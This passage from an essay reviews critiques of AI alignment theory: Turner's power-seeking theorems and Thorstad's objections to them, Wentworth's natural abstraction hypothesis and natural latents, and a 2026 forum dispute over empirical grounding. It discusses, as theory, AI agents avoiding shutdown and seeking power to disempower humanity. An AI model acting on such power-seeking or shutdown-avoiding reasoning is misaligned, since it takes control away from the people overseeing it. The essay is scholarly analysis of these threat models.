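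This shows that the counting argument is weak, but it doesn't show that AI won't seek power. When a reader asked about training a system for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce it.

### Thorstad's critique

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that power helps with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The usual argument that AI threatens human survival needs the third claim.

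His first of three objections to the theorems is that they support the wrong premise. Evidence that agents avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to.

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the only alternative is a room with three, the best state lies in Dreamland under 97 per cent of reward assignments. By the reasoning of the theorems, most agents would go there, so engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. Someone might reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means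 giving up counting states as a way to predict behaviour.

The third objection is that counting rearranged rewards doesn't show how an actual agent is likely to behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these values, one of the crimes has the highest value. But the person's upbringing could not easily have swapped the values around, so it isn't luck that they are not a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion of rearrangements that favor crime without making the person any more dangerous.

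The second and third objections seem to rule out predicting behaviour from the count alone. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable models will understand what people want. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, said it would not. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, as Zhou and Ackerman's experiments on models' preferences also suggest.

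An author's public correction can fail to reach his critics. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't cite Turner's disavowal, although Turner had published it two years earlier and made a closely related point about counting. Thorstad had raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

Part of the original idea has survived. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, and states it more generally than the theorems do. But it concedes that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so the general tendency doesn't help predict what the agent will do. This is a much weaker claim than people usually took from the theorems.

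Turner doesn't seem to have ever overclaimed on purpose. He hedged, called his conjecture a conjecture, and believed in the approach enough to spend years on it. Readers could tell from these labels what he had and hadn't proved, but using them didn't lead him to question whether optimal policies were the right thing to study.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis had its label from the start. In 2021 he divided it into three claims:

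- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures whatever is relevant far away from it.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.
- Many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn roughly the same summaries.

If all three are true, an advanced AI probably has a concept of a tree close to ours, and perhaps a concept close to human values that researchers might be able to find and use.

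*The Telephone Theorem* supports the first claim. It takes its name from the game in which people whisper a message down a line. If M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth person hears, then

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information can only fall, and never below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Whatever survives a long chain must therefore pass through nearly every later step almost perfectly. For example, if each person passes on a single bit and gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 0.56 bits survive ten steps but only about 0.013 survive a hundred.

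This doesn't establish the other two claims. If everyone in the line reliably passed on whether the original message had an even number of letters, that fact would survive any distance, but hardly anyone would consider it a useful concept. To connect the theorem to minds, Wentworth needed a further argument about which of the surviving facts minds learn to represent.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a broader version of this complaint in March 2023, in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They separated the hypothesis that minds share abstractions from Wentworth's particular mathematical account of what abstractions are, and wrote more formal proofs of several of his results. They concluded that several key claims still lacked theoretical support and that the work's relevance to alignment was unclear, and they criticised the shortage of experiments. They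 spent much of their effort working out what the claims were, which critics of a precise conjecture don't have to do.

### What natural latents add

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 work on natural latents answers part of the critique. A latent is a variable inside someone's model of the world that they use to explain what they observe. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents, A and B. The theorem needs two conditions:

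1. Mediation: once we know A, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
2. Redundancy: we can work out B from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

It follows that B is a function of A, so Bob's concept can be expressed in terms of Alice's. The proof in the exact case is short. Given A, the observations are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. B can be computed from either, so given A, B is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so A must determine the value of B.

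For example, let X₁ and X₂ each be 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. Once we know the coin's bias, we can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, and we can almost certainly work out the bias from either batch alone. The bias therefore meets both conditions almost exactly. The theorem itself allows for small errors in the conditions, a qualification Wentworth had left to the comments with mutual information.

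The theorem doesn't cover every concept. Whether the total number of heads is even depends on all 2,000 flips, so neither batch alone reveals it, just as neither signal alone reveals the key in the XOR example. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, whereas a person and an AI may predict very differently. It shows when concepts can be translated, but not how often minds have such concepts.

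Human values are the concept that matters most here, and they may not have a clean definition. A reader of the True Names post argued that people's preferences are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, so what an AI should do with them is partly a question about what we ought to want. Wentworth replied to another doubter that things often look messy only until someone finds the right concept. He also suggested that it might always be wrong to say the world itself is messy, though he called the argument for this debatable. He accepted that it would count against his view if many smart people failed to find a clean definition despite strong incentives. But he said so few people have the necessary skill that their failures don't yet provide much evidence, and a defender could keep saying that for a long time.

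The experimental evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models represent things more like vision models do, though the similarity score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. In 2025 researchers at Cornell learned to translate between the internal representations of different text models without matched examples. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the models might share human concepts because they learned from data that people produced. Paulo and Belrose's mismatched autoencoder features are evidence against the hypothesis. None of these studies measured mediation and redundancy, and there still seems to be no decisive test as of late 2026.

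### How quickly each claim changed

| Claim | When objections came | Whether the author changed his mind | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mutual information defeats any adversary | In the comments on the post | He changed "precise" to "robust" but left the claim itself alone | A version that counts everything the adversary observes |
| Optimal policies are a good model of intelligent agents | Apparently soon after the first version | Yes, by 2022, and more fully in 2024 | The theorems, and a weaker claim about power |
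| Minds share natural abstractions | Detailed critique about two years after the 2021 statement | No, but he made the mathematics more precise | A theorem about when concepts can be translated |

The speed of correction had little to do with how confident the author sounded. The XOR counterexample takes four lines, and anyone who checks them has to accept that the claim needs a qualification. Ngo objected to a definition, and Turner could reasonably reply that every model simplifies. Turner agreed only years later, once he better understood how training works. Wentworth's hypothesis was at first so vague that its critics had to make it precise before they could say what was missing.

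Claims also drew criticism without being exaggerated. Critics attacked a carefully hedged theorem and a claim with "hypothesis" in its name at least as thoroughly as they attacked the flat assertion about mutual information. But all three claims came from prominent researchers on a forum where people like to argue, so an unknown author's claims might have been received differently. Only one of the three was a flat assertion, which is too few to show that bluntness makes no difference.

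The harm varied more. The mistake about mutual information confused some readers, but we have no sign that anyone built much on it. Turner lost thousands of hours to his mistake, which he blamed partly on an inherited idea that training with rewards creates systems that want reward. With coherence arguments, people similarly built on a claim for years before someone examined its assumptions.

### The 2026 dispute over empirical grounding

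In 2026 a post on LessWrong compared agent foundations to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed his theories in algebraic symbols and elaborate graphs. The author had studied Lacan's tradition at length in college and remembered how satisfying the notation was to decipher. The author thought both fields risk building "castles in the sky" by stacking theories on other theories, and proposed that theorists state their assumptions explicitly, ideally as axioms, so that others could judge whether to accept them.

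One reader replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence because it doesn't exist. Altair had said much the same about powerful agents in *Agent foundations*, adding that building one would be too dangerous to be worth the information. The reader also argued that almost all experiments on current AI are of unknown relevance to the systems people are worried about, and that it would be better to spend decades inventing a flashlight that sees through walls than to map everything under the street lamps.

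Another reader thought theorists exaggerate this problem. This reader argued that many kinds of superintelligence are possible, but the kind people build will probably depend on how they get there, so today's systems are informative even if they are not typical of minds in general. The same reader distrusted any approach that makes claims about all minds. The first reader answered that an AI might invent an entirely new way of building AI, and today's systems would then be a poor guide.

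Others thought the comparison with Lacan was unfair. The post seemed to accuse the field both of lacking rigour and of caring too much about formal rigour, and one commenter listed several theorists, including Christiano, Kosoy and Turner, whose work didn't fit the description. The argument has evidently not settled into two camps. In June, *"AF needs empirical grounding" is a meaningless valley of compromise* was published, and five days later an unfinished draft appeared that aimed at a Kantian refutation of agent foundations.

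The three claims above suggest that whether a strong claim gets corrected depends on what the theorist is claiming. The flaw in the claim about mutual information could be found without an experiment. Turner's theorems could also be checked without one, but whether they described AI depended on how training works, and he changed his mind after learning more about that. Only measurements can show whether the concepts inside a real model satisfy mediation and redundancy.

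A speaker had already asked for such measurements in a talk surveying the field. Researchers had spent years developing mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 they had had AI systems that could at least simulate agency. The speaker asked why so few people had checked whether Claude finds natural abstractions, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as one of the theories describes. The speaker would have been happy with either answer, since finding out why the mathematics didn't apply would also be progress.

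A few people have started to make the connection. In the debate over Altair's post, one theorist cited an experiment by Peter Bloem as loose evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program. In the experiment, training a model first on data resembling the output of random programs improved its later predictions of text. The theorist said he was looking for a better example. Another reader suggested analysing one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, assuming that its design and training methods are public. A theorist who did so could name the concepts to test and the largest acceptable error before looking inside the model.
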